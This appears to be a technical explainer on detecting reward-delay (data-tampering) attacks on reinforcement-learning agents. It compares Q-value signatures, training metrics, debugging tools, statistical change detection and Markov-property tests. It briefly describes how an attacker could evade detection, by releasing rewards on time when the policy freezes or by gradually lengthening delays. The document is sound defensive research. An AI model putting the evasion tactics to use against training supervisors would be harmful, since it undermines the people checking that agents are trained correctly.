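Unless the attacker discards rewards, their long-run average stays the same, which limits how far the attack can reverse the Q-values. If the attacker can store unlimited rewards and the agent chooses uniformly, the Q-values could reach 0 for A and 1 for B, the exact reverse of the true values. If the agent takes A on 90% of steps, only 10% of the rewards are 0, so the attacker can at best lower A to 0.89 while raising B to 1. Limiting the delay to 8 steps would weaken the attack further.

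The average predicted value would still match the average reward in all these cases. But the Q-values would no longer be nearly equal, so a supervisor who looked only for a vanishing gap between them would miss the more capable attacker.

### Comparing two estimates of the same value

One possible check uses two standard ways of estimating an action's value under a fixed policy, and it requires no knowledge of the true rewards or their timing. One-step TD learning adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. Monte Carlo estimation averages the whole discounted return after the rewards have come in. Only the TD method relies on the current state containing everything relevant about the past.

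In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) use the difference between such estimates to detect missing information in the state. They call this difference the λ-discrepancy, after the parameter λ that moves an estimate from one-step TD (λ = 0) to Monte Carlo (λ = 1). They prove that the discrepancy is exactly zero in every Markov problem and almost always non-zero in a broad class of problems where the agent sees only part of the state.

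Their example is a T-shaped maze in which a colour at the start shows which way to turn at the end. An agent without memory cannot use that colour when it reaches the junction. A delayed reward is similar because the rewards still on their way are part of the system's true state, but the agent cannot see them. Allen and colleagues did not study late or tampered rewards, so applying their measure to this attack is an inference.

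The one-state problem shows how it could work. The discount factor is 0.9, and a fixed policy takes A on 90% of steps. The values below are for continuing with that policy rather than acting optimally.

| Rewards and method | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Timely, one-step TD | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Timely, Monte Carlo | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| One step late, one-step TD | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| One step late, Monte Carlo | 9.09 | 8.19 |

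When rewards arrive late, the TD estimates for the actions are equal, but the Monte Carlo estimates still differ because the Monte Carlo return includes the reward for A, which arrives one step later. Both methods use the same delayed log, so the difference between their estimates shows that something is wrong even if the attacker has handled every record of the rewards.

The same reasoning may explain why DDPG handled late rewards better in *Foresee then Evaluate* when its update target covered more steps. A longer target is closer to a Monte Carlo return.

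To run the check, the supervisor has to freeze the policy and collect enough episodes for the Monte Carlo averages to be reliable, because whole returns are noisy. The check fails when the discount factor is 0, because both methods then estimate only the current reward and so agree. They also agree in the two-state problem with a one-step delay, because the state there reveals the late reward and the delayed problem is still Markov.

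### From tables to neural networks

These calculations apply to Q-values in a table, and a DQN may behave differently. Kara shows that Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge on non-Markov data even with linear function approximation, which computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of fixed features and is much simpler than a neural network.

Kara identifies special cases in which linear Q-learning converges. In one, the features divide the states and actions into separate groups, which is equivalent to using a table. In another, the features can represent the averaged rewards and transitions exactly. Linear Q-learning also converges if the exploration policy stays close enough to the policy that always takes the highest-rated action. A DQN is not designed to meet any of these conditions during training.

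Linear Q-learning can also fail to converge when the rewards are timely and Markov, so unstable values in a network would not be enough to show a delay. A network's shared weights could spread a misplaced reward to states that never received it, or blur the small differences between states that allow a table to recover the credit. The table-based predictions are best read as tendencies to look for in a DQN.

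### Predicted signatures

The calculations suggest several traces that a delay could leave in the value estimates. An ordinary fault might leave some of them too.

| Predicted signature | When it is absent |
|---|---|
| Action gaps shrink towards zero as training settles. | The state still shows the action that earned the late reward; the replay buffer mixes policies; different histories lead to the same state; or the attacker chooses rewards after seeing the action. In the last three cases the gap may be large but wrong. |
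| Rewards for the same state and action vary more than the task explains, so squared TD errors stay high. | The state determines the late reward, or the agent earns nearly the same reward on every step. In a task with very random rewards, the increase may be too small to see. |
| The Q-values settle at different levels when the exploration rate changes. | The state determines the late reward, or the change in exploration does not alter the average reward that arrives in each state. |
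| One-step TD and Monte Carlo estimates disagree for a fixed policy. | The state determines the late rewards, the discount factor is 0, or the delay is so long that discounting removes most of the difference. |
| Value estimates stay flat although the agent sometimes succeeds. | The task pays rewards throughout the episode, or the attacker delivers the final rewards in a later episode. |
| The average predicted value departs from the average reward, or the mean TD error from zero. | Always absent once a table of Q-values has converged, if the attacker only delays rewards and discards none. |

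## Can training metrics tell an attack from an ordinary failure?

Training metrics can show that a run is failing, but they reveal little about the cause. A poor learning rate, weak exploration or a coding error can produce most of the symptoms of a reward delay. For example, an off-by-one error that stores each reward with the action after the one that earned it gives the learner the same data as an attacker who delays every reward by one step. No metric that depends only on that data can distinguish the two.

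Programmers do make such mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes off-by-one errors in its chapter on common failures. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) lists bugs in standard libraries that lost rewards without raising an error. Version 0.4.2 of the library Tianshou dropped the rewards an agent earned while its opponent was moving. In Gymnasium 1.3, the successor to OpenAI Gym, one setting left the first reward of almost every episode out of the statistics. The logged return could then differ from the score on independent test episodes, just as it would if an attacker were discarding rewards.

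### What a delay would do to each metric

The table covers six metrics that practitioners often log. Only the return has been plotted during a reward-delay attack, so the other entries in the middle column are inferences from how Q-learning credits late rewards. These inferences assume a task where the delay does real harm.

| Metric | Probable effect of a delay | Ordinary causes of the same reading |
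|---|---|---|
| Return | Stays near the level of random play, or rises slowly and levels off too low. | A learning rate that is too high or too low, weak exploration, many coding errors, an unlucky seed. |
| TD loss (mean squared TD error) | Stays high if rewards vary from step to step, but may be low if they are rare. | High: an excessive learning rate or a badly timed target network. Low: an agent that never finds a reward. |
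| Mean Q-value | Settles at a level that fits the low rewards. | Any fault that makes the agent play badly. |
| Action gap | Usually shrinks, but may stay large and favour the wrong action. | Small: a low learning rate, or a state that leaves out something important. Wrong: weak exploration. |
| Policy entropy (how evenly the agent spreads its choices) | Stays high if computed from the Q-values. | A low learning rate, or actions that really are about equally good. |
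| Uncertainty | May fall as it does in a healthy run. | A healthy run, or an agent that has settled on a bad policy. |

A high TD loss is weak evidence of failure, let alone of an attack. In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) note that the loss trend need not match the agent's performance, because the agent's data changes as it learns and reaches new states.

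A very high mean Q-value can sometimes suggest an ordinary failure rather than an attack. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, no correct Q-value can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. An attacker who releases one genuine reward per step cannot raise that limit. A mean Q-value of 10,000 would therefore suggest that the network's training has become unstable, perhaps because of its learning rate or target network. This is only a hint that there was no attack, because delayed rewards might also help to destabilise a neural network.

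Policy entropy depends on how the practitioner computes it. A DQN doesn't output action probabilities, but a softmax over its Q-values produces them. With Q-values of 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.58, and with equal Q-values it rises to 0.69, the maximum for two actions. Entropy computed from counts of the agent's actions could be low in the same run, because a tiny difference between two almost equal Q-values decides the choice, and the agent may repeat one action for a long time.

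Uncertainty may be the least useful of the six metrics. Debugging tools measure uncertainty due to the agent's lack of knowledge, which should shrink as it gathers data. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, estimates this by switching off random parts of the network several times and comparing the outputs. Late rewards add noise, but an agent that has seen a state thousands of times can still become confident in a wrong value. High uncertainty would be at least as consistent with weak exploration as with a delay.

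Combining metrics could rule out more explanations. Suppose the agent has explored widely, its Q-values have settled and its uncertainty has fallen, yet its action gaps are close to zero in states where the choice of action clearly matters. Weak exploration and a low learning rate don't explain this well, but a state representation that leaves out needed information does. Developers do make that mistake. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) list it in *μPRL* among the real faults they collected from programmers' posts and code repositories.

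### How much do healthy runs vary?

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory moves, among other things, so two runs of the same program can end very differently. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that, in a small grid world, agents that differed only in their seeds had test success rates from about 26% to 67%. Training success rates did little to predict these differences. One agent that succeeded in 39% of training attempts reached 67% in the test, while another with 46% in training reached only 53%.

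On some tasks, an agent learns well with some seeds and badly with others. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports results for Q-learning agents trained with 50 seeds on a simulated gene-therapy task. When the agents could not see a relevant part of the state, many ended in a dense cluster of low returns, and the others spread over a range of higher ones. Sixteen of the 50 completed a key part of the task at most 15% of the time. When the agents could see that part of the state, they all finished near the top. A reward delay also hides part of the state, namely the rewards that have yet to arrive. An agent with delayed rewards might therefore do well with some seeds and fail with others, and a supervisor would naturally attribute the difference to luck.

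*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, shows how many runs it takes to measure normal performance. It trained each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score. It shrank to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five, after which more seeds helped little. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, three seeds understated the variation because the first three runs happened to agree, which made the interval narrower than it was with all 20.

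Results vary much less between runs in other set-ups. *GzDRL* (2026), which trained a simulated drone to hover, found a standard deviation of about 7% of the mean across five seeds. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports average variances between 0.001 and 0.006 for success rates, or standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. Its agents learned from fixed datasets, so they did not have to find good experience for themselves. Figures from other set-ups could be far off, so a supervisor needs healthy runs of the same task and algorithm for comparison.

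*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to using reinforcement learning on models that have already had some training, works out how many seeds a researcher needs to confirm an improvement. A gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points takes about 100. Both figures fit a standard formula:

seeds per group ≈ 16 × σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference to be detected and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. In Pong, the attack lowered scores by as much as 40 points. If σ were 5 points for healthy runs, a single run would be enough to reveal a drop that large, but a 2-point drop from a milder delay would be indistinguishable from the normal variation between seeds. The formula also assumes that scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so it does not suit a task where healthy runs sometimes fail completely.

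### RLExplorer, an automatic debugger

Bouchoucha and colleagues built RLExplorer to diagnose faults while an agent trains. The tool records rewards, actions, states, network weights and other data, and displays a warning when a check fails. The researchers set the default thresholds by trial and error and had practitioners review them. These are the checks most relevant to a delay:

| What RLExplorer checks | When it warns |
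|---|---|
| Return | Early on, its variability stays almost perfectly on a straight trend (error below 0.1). Late in training, the trend in variability is steeper than 0.25, or the return is stuck at a low level. |
| Entropy of the actions | It rises or stagnates early on, changes quickly late in training, or fluctuates at any time. |
| Repeated actions | The agent takes more than 10 identical actions in an episode. |
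| Uncertainty | The network's outputs under dropout have an average standard deviation above 0.5. |
| Network updates | Two successive updates change the predictions for the same inputs by 0.1 or more, measured by KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions). |
| Exploration rate | It does not change steadily in one direction, or its rate of change shifts too fast (second derivative above 0.22). |
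| Q-targets | The program's update targets differ from those that RLExplorer computes. |

"Early" and "late" mean the first and last 20% of episodes. The researchers tested RLExplorer on 11 faulty programs from questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The accepted answers identified 12 faults, and RLExplorer correctly diagnosed 10. It increased running time by 3% to 25%, and by 16% on average.

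These results show that many ordinary faults leave a recognisable trace, but the sample was small and nearly all the programs used DQN on simple tasks. The researchers examined RLExplorer's extra warnings by hand and judged them relevant to the known faults. But every program in the sample was faulty, so they didn't measure how often RLExplorer warns about a healthy one.

One of the two faults that RLExplorer missed resembles the problem of delayed rewards. A program computed its discounted rewards incorrectly, and RLExplorer has no check for that calculation, which programmers can write in several valid ways. It did warn that uncertainty was not falling and that the final returns were far below the maximum. The program used REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly from the returns of whole episodes, so the example does not test Q-learning. RLExplorer might well respond similarly to a DQN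 with delayed rewards, giving several warnings that learning is going badly but none about the rewards.

The check on Q-targets would miss a late reward, even though it examines the quantity that the reward corrupts, because it tests only the arithmetic. In the Q-learning example near the start, a misplaced reward of −1 lowered the update target from 3.7 to 1.7. RLExplorer would apply the same formula to the same recorded reward and also get 1.7, so the check would pass. It would get a different answer only if it had information that the reward belonged to another step.

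The warnings could mislead a supervisor. An attacked Pong agent would probably trigger the warning for a return that stays low. Bouchoucha and colleagues name a poor exploration rate as a likely cause of abnormal returns, so the supervisor might spend days adjusting exploration. They suggest that a future version could check whether the environment has the Markov property. That check would be much better suited to detecting this attack, since a delay makes rewards depend on earlier actions.

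People reading the metrics without a tool may do worse. In a separate test, 15 practitioners looked for five planted faults in a simple DQN program. They found an average of 0.87 faults by hand and 3.13 with RLExplorer. Six found none by hand, even though the researchers had marked the faulty places in the code. Everyone worked by hand first, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the program.

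### Comparing a suspect agent with healthy ones

Mutation testing is a more formal way to decide whether an agent is abnormal. Researchers plant a known fault in a program and check whether a test can distinguish the faulty version from the original. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues did this with a tool called RLMutation in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023). They trained 20 healthy and 20 faulty agents for each setting, using three algorithms on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft).

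Their main test compares the rewards of the two groups and counts a fault as detected if the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and at least half a standard deviation. They treated a result as inconclusive if the statistical power was below 80%, meaning the test would miss a difference of the observed size more than one time in five. With 20 agents per group, reaching 80% power requires a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. Healthy DQN agents averaged 414 in CartPole with a standard deviation of 143, so a fault would have to lower the average reward by about 130 points to count, assuming faulty agents vary equally. PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, scored exactly 500 with every seed. Faults are therefore harder to detect in unstable learners like DQN than in steadier ones.

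Tambon and colleagues also tried a test that makes better use of unusual runs. They repeatedly drew samples of 10 agents and measured how much the rewards of healthy agents differed from those of other healthy agents. They then checked whether the differences between healthy and faulty agents were larger. This test detected some faults that the comparison of rewards had missed, but it missed others.

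One planted fault, Repeat, partly resembles a one-step delay. At every step, it gives the agent the previous reward together with the previous observation. Every test detected it for DQN on both tasks and missed it for PPO. For A2C, which like PPO learns a policy directly, only the distance test detected it, and only in CartPole.

The DQN result does not establish that a reward delay alone would show up, because Repeat also gives the agent an out-of-date state. CartPole normally gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, so the previous reward nearly always equals the current one, and the damage there must have come almost entirely from the old state. In LunarLander the rewards vary, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the old reward from that of the old state.

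Another fault, No Reverse, puts rewards in the wrong order when the program adds up an episode's discounted return. The tests detected it for PPO and A2C on both tasks, which suggests a wrong order can do serious harm. Tambon and colleagues could not apply it to DQN because DQN doesn't calculate returns that way.

Thomas and colleagues' tool, μPRL, compares agents in pairs. A healthy agent and a faulty one train with the same seed, then both attempt test episodes. The tool uses Fisher's test, a standard method for comparing two proportions, to check whether their numbers of successes differ significantly. It counts the fault as detected if at least half of the pairs differ, leaving out pairs in which the faulty agent did better. The experiments used 10 pairs per setting. None of the 15 faults that Thomas and colleagues propose delays a reward. They took these faults from problems that developers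 had reported, so late rewards may be rare in practice, or developers may not recognise them.

Gou and Lu tested a fault that is closer to a pure delay. It replaces a reward with the previous step's reward and leaves the state unchanged, so when it affects every step, it delays every reward by one step. They injected this and other faults into PPO agents on four simulated control tasks and tried two checks on the learning curve. One required the return to rise by a set amount during training. The other raised an alarm if the final return was more than three standard deviations from the mean of ten fault-free runs with different seeds.

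Checking for the required rise detected at most 10% of runs on any task when a fault affected at most 10% of the values, and between 33% and 48% when it affected every value. Comparing runs with healthy seeds detected at most 21% of those in which only some values were wrong. Variation between seeds explains much of this. On HalfCheetah, a running task, changing a single value moved the final return by a median of 85 points, while the standard deviation across healthy seeds was 146.

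Most of the undetected faults also did little damage. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both checks, 723 produced policies no more than three standard deviations worse than the healthy mean. These figures combine all the faults, so they don't isolate the effect of late rewards. Gou and Lu also caution that the result may not hold for sparse rewards, image inputs or replay buffers, all of which are present when a DQN learns Pong. In their tasks, the agent got informative rewards throughout each episode, so a one-step delay may have left it with most of the information it needed.

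### Can a classifier learn to recognise the cause?

A more ambitious approach is to train a classifier on many failed runs with known causes. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, tested this on 5,542 training traces from 38 real programs with planted faults. The programs trained ordinary neural networks rather than reinforcement learning agents. The classifier used metrics from the first five passes through the data to choose among four types of fault.

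The classifier's accuracy was 0.469 when the training data included other runs of the same programs. On programs absent from the training data, accuracy fell to 0.279, and the confidence interval included the 0.25 expected from guessing. More complex classifiers from earlier work had accuracies above 0.65 on programs in the training data, but only 0.32 on new ones.

Jahan found that the classifier had mostly learned which faults were common in which programs. In 62% of cases, the same metrics were enough to identify which of the 38 programs had produced a trace, while guessing would be right less than 3% of the time. In a version of the task with six fault types, she also shuffled the fault labels within each program, so that the labels no longer matched the faults. Accuracy fell only from 0.47 to 0.41, compared with 0.17 expected from guessing.

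Detecting a problem was easier than identifying its cause. Given one run whose loss exploded and one stable run, both from unseen programs, a classifier rated the exploding run as more at risk about 98% of the time. Nearly all the explosions happened in the first pass through the data, so they were easy to spot. Two existing tools with fixed rules were too sensitive to help with diagnosis, because one raised a warning on 94% of the traces and the other on all of them.

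A classifier for reward delays could have the same problem. If most of its attacked examples came from Pong and most of its healthy ones from Breakout, it could score well by recognising the game. A fair test would use games and algorithms that were entirely absent from the classifier's training data. *Deep4ge* (2026) provides a larger collection of 14,227 neural-network runs with seven categories of fault. However, a detector for this attack would need labelled runs with delayed rewards, and no public collection appears to have any.

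### Why most alarms would be false

Even a symptom that every attacked run shows can be poor evidence of an attack if ordinary failures are common. Suppose an organisation trains 100,000 agents and an attacker delays the rewards of 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that every attacked run fails, as do 20% of clean runs. These rates are invented, but a 20% failure rate is plausible for a difficult task.

| | Runs | Failed runs |
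|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 100 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 19,980 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20,080 |

Raising an alarm on every failed run would catch all 100 attacks, but only 100 of the 20,080 alarms (about 0.5%) would be correct. A failed run is still five times as likely as a randomly chosen run to have been attacked, so a failure justifies a quick check of the rewards but isn't enough evidence to report a break-in.

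An extra symptom would help only if it were much rarer in ordinary failures than in attacked runs. If near-zero action gaps appeared in 90% of attacked runs and 10% of ordinary failures, an alarm that required both symptoms would be right about 4% of the time. For the alarm to be right half the time, the extra symptom would have to be 200 times as common in attacked runs as in ordinary failures. None of the metrics in the first table seems likely to come near that. An attack is a more likely explanation if there is already reason for suspicion, such as an intruder found on the network. If 1 run in 10 were attacked, a failed run would have a 36% chance of having been attacked.

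Repeating the run is a better use of a supervisor's time than studying its metrics. If clean runs fail independently 20% of the time, about 1 in 3,000 will fail with five new seeds in a row. At the original rate of 1 attack in 1,000, five failures would raise the probability of an attack to about 76%. This calculation assumes that ordinary failures happen by chance, but a coding error or a bad learning rate would also make all five runs fail.

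The supervisor can separate those cases by running the same code with the same settings on a machine the attacker does not control. A bug in the code would still affect training there, but a compromised scheduler would not. The supervisor should compare scores across several runs rather than expect to reproduce one run exactly. Two runs with the same seed were identical in *GzDRL*. Gou and Lu also obtained identical weights on a single machine, but not when they split the work between two machines. Small differences in the software were enough to change the result.

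### A sudden fall in a trained agent

An attack on an agent that already plays well is easier to flag because the agent's earlier scores provide a comparison, and because its seed, learning rate and exploration have evidently worked so far. Sarkar and colleagues found that the scores of pre-trained agents fell quickly once the delays began, and standard statistical methods can detect such a drop.

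One such method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for monitoring industrial production. It keeps a running total of how far scores fall below the expected level. To catch falls in an agent's scores, the supervisor updates the total S after each episode:

new S = max(0, S + expected score − actual score − allowance)

The allowance absorbs small, ordinary shortfalls, and the total never drops below zero, so a long run of good games cannot offset a later decline. An alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. Suppose a Pong agent normally scores 18 with a standard deviation of 2. The supervisor sets the allowance at 1 and the threshold at 20, and the agent then scores as follows:

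| Episode | Score | Added to the total | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 17 | 29 (alarm) |

CUSUM can also detect smaller declines. If the average score fell from 18 to 15, many individual games would still look normal. But each game would add about 2 to the total, so the alarm would sound after about 11 games.

With these settings, the threshold is ten standard deviations. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, a healthy agent would set off a false alarm roughly once in 140,000 episodes, or once in 900 if the threshold were halved. Real scores would probably cause more false alarms, because Pong scores cannot exceed 21 and an agent that is still learning may score badly for long stretches. The supervisor should choose the threshold from the logs of healthy agents that continued to train.

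An alarm means that performance has changed, but the cause may not be an attack. A software update might have altered the game, or the programmer might have restarted training with an empty replay buffer or the wrong learning rate. Thomas and colleagues also list catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent loses a skill because its buffer contains too few examples of it. But such collapses may be much rarer than failures to learn at all. If 1% of clean runs collapsed and all other rates stayed the same, about 9% of alarms would be correct, instead of 0.5%.

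CUSUM is much less useful for a new agent. The expected score should rise during training, at a rate that varies between seeds, so there is no stable level to compare scores with. If the attack begins on the first step, there is also no change to detect. An attacker could also gradually lengthen the reward delays for a trained agent. If the supervisor kept recalculating the expected score from recent games, that score would fall along with the agent's performance, so it is safer to set the expected score before the agent resumes training and keep it constant.

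## Can the delay be found in the logged rewards?

A supervisor who has the stored transitions can sometimes find the delay by searching them for misplaced rewards. In a small problem with fixed rewards, a few dozen transitions may be enough. Random delays, rare rewards and image states make the search harder, and some delays leave no inconsistency in the log. Nobody appears to have tried the tests below on a reward-delay attack. The worked examples are original calculations.

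### Contradictory rewards

The simplest test applies when the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. If the log shows two rewards for one state and action, something is wrong. In the one-state problem, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. The table shows eight steps of that problem with a one-step delay, starting with a leftover reward of 0.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
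|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | A |
| Reward earned | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward logged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first contradiction comes at step 2, where A gets a 1 after getting a 0 at step 1. If the agent chooses uniformly, each visit to A is equally likely to log a 0 or a 1. The probability that n visits to A show no contradiction is therefore:

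2 × (1/2)^n = 2^(1 − n)

After 10 visits, this is about 0.2%.

Contradictions take longer to appear once the agent has a strong preference. If it takes A on 90% of steps, the probability of seeing no contradiction in n visits to A is 0.9^n + 0.1^n. This is still 35% after 10 visits and falls to 0.2% only after 59. An agent that always took A would log only 1s, with or without the delay. The best place to look is therefore the early part of training, when the agent explores most.

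This test never raises a false alarm on a clean log if the state and action fully determine the reward. If the reward also depends on the next state, the supervisor should compare only records that share the same next state. If the reward itself is partly random, contradictions are normal and don't prove an attack.

Rare rewards weaken the test. If the agent earns a nonzero reward on one step in 50, a delay changes the logged reward on at most two steps in 50, the step where the agent earned the reward and the step where it arrives. The contradiction appears only if the agent returns to one of those states and takes the same action.

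This check is even weaker when the states are images, because the same screen hardly ever comes up twice. The supervisor could group similar screens, but this creates false contradictions. For example, a Pong screen in which the ball just misses the paddle looks much like one in which the ball just touches it, but the rewards that follow can differ.

### Testing for a lag

A second test, which also works when rewards are random, is to check whether the state and action from k steps ago help predict the logged reward once the current state and action are known. If rewards are Markov and on time, the earlier state and action don't help for any k.

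In the simplest version of the test, the supervisor takes all records with the same state and action, groups them by the agent's action k steps earlier, and compares the groups' average rewards. In the table above, from step 2 onwards, the logged reward is 1 whenever the previous action was A and 0 whenever it was B. If the delay is fixed, the reward depends most strongly on the earlier action when k equals the delay, so the test can also reveal the delay's length, which none of the usual training metrics does.

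For a larger problem, the supervisor could train two models to predict the logged reward, one using only the current state and action and the other also using those from k steps earlier. If the second model makes clearly smaller errors on episodes that neither model trained on, the logged reward depends on history. Whatever the size of the problem, the test needs the transitions in their original order, with the ends of episodes marked, so a random sample from the replay buffer won't work.

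The amount of data required depends on ρ, the correlation between the logged reward and the earlier action. For an 80% chance of detecting the dependence at the 5% significance level, a standard approximation is:

steps needed ≈ 7.85 / ρ²

The next table applies this to the one-state problem with uniform choice, testing for a lag of one step. In the noisy version, A earns 1 60% of the time and B earns 1 40% of the time. Otherwise the reward is 0. The random attacker holds eight rewards, including the newest, and releases one at random, so the probability that a reward is exactly one step late is 7/8 × 1/8, or about 0.11.

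| Rewards | Every reward one step late | Random release from a store of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A handful of steps | About 660 steps |
| Noisy | About 200 steps | About 16,000 steps |

Random delays therefore make the test much less sensitive, but long training runs may still provide enough data. These figures are for a problem with one state, however. With thousands of states, the same amount of data would contain far fewer samples of each.

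The supervisor usually won't know the delay in advance and will have to try several lags. Testing lags 1 to 8 at the 5% level could give a clean run a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by eight brings this back to about 5%, which is still too high for an organisation that trains thousands of agents. With a long log, the supervisor can use a much stricter threshold and still expect to detect a delay.

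Each game of Pong provides little evidence of a delay, since a 21–0 loss contains only 21 nonzero rewards. But when the reward for a point arrives eight steps late, the screen from eight steps earlier shows who won the point even if the current screen does not, so that earlier screen should predict the reward well.

The comparison is harder when the states are images. A single Pong screen does not show which way the ball is moving, so an earlier screen would help to predict the reward even in a run with no delay. Using several consecutive screens as the state should remove most of this problem. If the state still lacks some relevant information, the lag test will show that history matters, and the supervisor will not know whether the cause is the incomplete state or a delay.

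### A formal test of the Markov property

The lag test is a special case of testing whether a decision process has the Markov property, a problem statisticians have studied. In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) presented what they believe was the first valid statistical test of this property for sequential decisions. They wanted to help researchers choose how much history to include in an agent's state, and did not study attacks.

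The null hypothesis is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The alternative is that it also depends on earlier steps, either because the process has a longer memory or because part of its state is hidden.

The test compares the errors of two models. The forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the backward model predicts the previous state and action from the current ones. In a Markov process, the current step contains everything that connects the past with the future, so the errors of the two models are unrelated. If history matters, the errors tend to be correlated. With the settings that Shi and colleagues used, the procedure is:

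1. Draw 100 random pairs of frequencies and use them to convert the states and actions into sines and cosines. The averages of these waves describe a whole distribution, so the test can pick up changes other than a shift in the mean.
2. Split the recorded trajectories into three groups. For each group, train both models on the other two groups, using random forests (collections of decision trees).
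3. In each held-out group, multiply the forward error by the backward error and average the products over all steps. Repeat this with up to eight extra steps between the past and the future.
4. Scale the averages for the sample size, take the largest, and compare it with a threshold obtained by simulating what chance alone would produce. If it exceeds the threshold, reject the Markov hypothesis.

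The expected product is zero under the null hypothesis even if only one of the two models is correct, which makes the test less sensitive to modelling errors. Shi and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level, such as 5%, as the trajectories become longer or more numerous. They assume that the models become accurate quickly enough and that the behaviour policy stays fixed.

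In simulations of patients with type 1 diabetes, blood glucose depended on the previous four hours. Each data set had 10, 15 or 20 patients, with 1,344 hourly records per patient. The test's false-alarm rate was close to the chosen level in almost all settings, and the test detected the dependence on earlier hours more often when there were more patients.

The researchers then applied the test to 1,100 hourly records from each of six real patients, lengthening the history in the state each time the test rejected the Markov hypothesis. The first four p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. Using a 1% significance level, the researchers concluded that the state needed four hours of history.

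Another experiment used a puzzle in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. With 50 to 200 trajectories, the test rejected the Markov hypothesis well over half the time in almost all settings at the 10% significance level. Adding the tiger's true position to the state lowered the rejection rate to about the chosen significance level.

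The diabetes result shows why a rejection is weak evidence of an attack. Nobody had tampered with the patients' records, yet the test rejected the Markov hypothesis three times, apparently correctly, before the state contained enough history.

The test examines next states, not rewards. Shi and colleagues assume that the reward can be worked out from the state, the action and the next state, and they note that this is always true if the next state includes the reward. A supervisor looking for a delay would therefore have to add the logged reward to the next state. In the one-state problem, the test should then detect the delay, because the logged reward depends on an earlier action. Eight extra steps would cover fixed delays of up to nine steps, including the 8-step delay in Sarkar and colleagues' fixed-delay baseline.

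A DQN changes its policy throughout training, so the supervisor would also have to freeze the policy and collect new data while the attack continued. The attacker in Sarkar and colleagues' model can read the learner's memory, so it might notice that the network had stopped changing and avoid this check by releasing rewards on time.

### Two Markov violation scores

A formal test gives a yes-or-no answer, but a practitioner may want to know how badly the Markov property fails. Mysore (2025) proposed a score for this in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*. The score is based on partial correlations, which measure the linear relationship between two variables after accounting for the influence of others.

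For each pair of variables and each lag of two or more steps, the null hypothesis is that the partial correlation is zero. The procedure starts with 1,000 to 2,000 steps recorded from a trained agent. An existing method for finding causal links in time series, called PCMCI, then estimates the partial correlations and their p-values at lags of up to five steps. The score keeps the links with p-values of 0.05 or less and combines them as follows:

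score = Σ (k − 1) × |partial correlation| × (−ln p) / [ N² × Σ (k − 1) ]

Here N is the number of variables and k is the lag. The numerator sums over the links that were kept, and the denominator sums over lags 2 to 5. For example, suppose CartPole's four variables have one kept link, at lag 3, with a partial correlation of 0.28 and a p-value of 0.00001. The numerator is 2 × 0.28 × 11.5 = 6.4 and the denominator is 16 × 10 = 160, so the score is 0.04. Because p-values shrink as the sample grows, the same dependence gets a higher score in a longer log, so scores are comparable only between logs of similar length.

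Mysore tested the score on PPO agents in CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, three standard control tasks. Without interference, the scores were close to zero. Adding independent random noise to the observations often reduced the returns sharply but barely changed the score. Noise that carried over from one step to the next raised the score. In CartPole, runs with scores of about 0.2 to 0.3 had returns of 200 to 250, while runs with scores of 0.7 to 0.9 had returns below 100.

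The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the score. With four variables and four lags there are 64 possible links, so about three would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance in an undisturbed run. Chance links are usually weak and add little to the score, which fits the near-zero scores in the undisturbed runs. A supervisor would still have to choose a cut-off from undisturbed runs of the same task.

Mysore computed the score from observations only. The supervisor could add rewards and actions but would have to align them carefully. The score excludes dependence at lag 1, because the next state should normally depend on the current one. If the log lists each reward beside the action it belongs to, a one-step delay creates a dependence at lag 1, so the score misses it. Listing the reward beside the next state moves this dependence to lag 2, which the score includes. With a maximum lag of five,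 the score would then cover delays of up to four steps, so detecting an 8-step delay would require a larger maximum.

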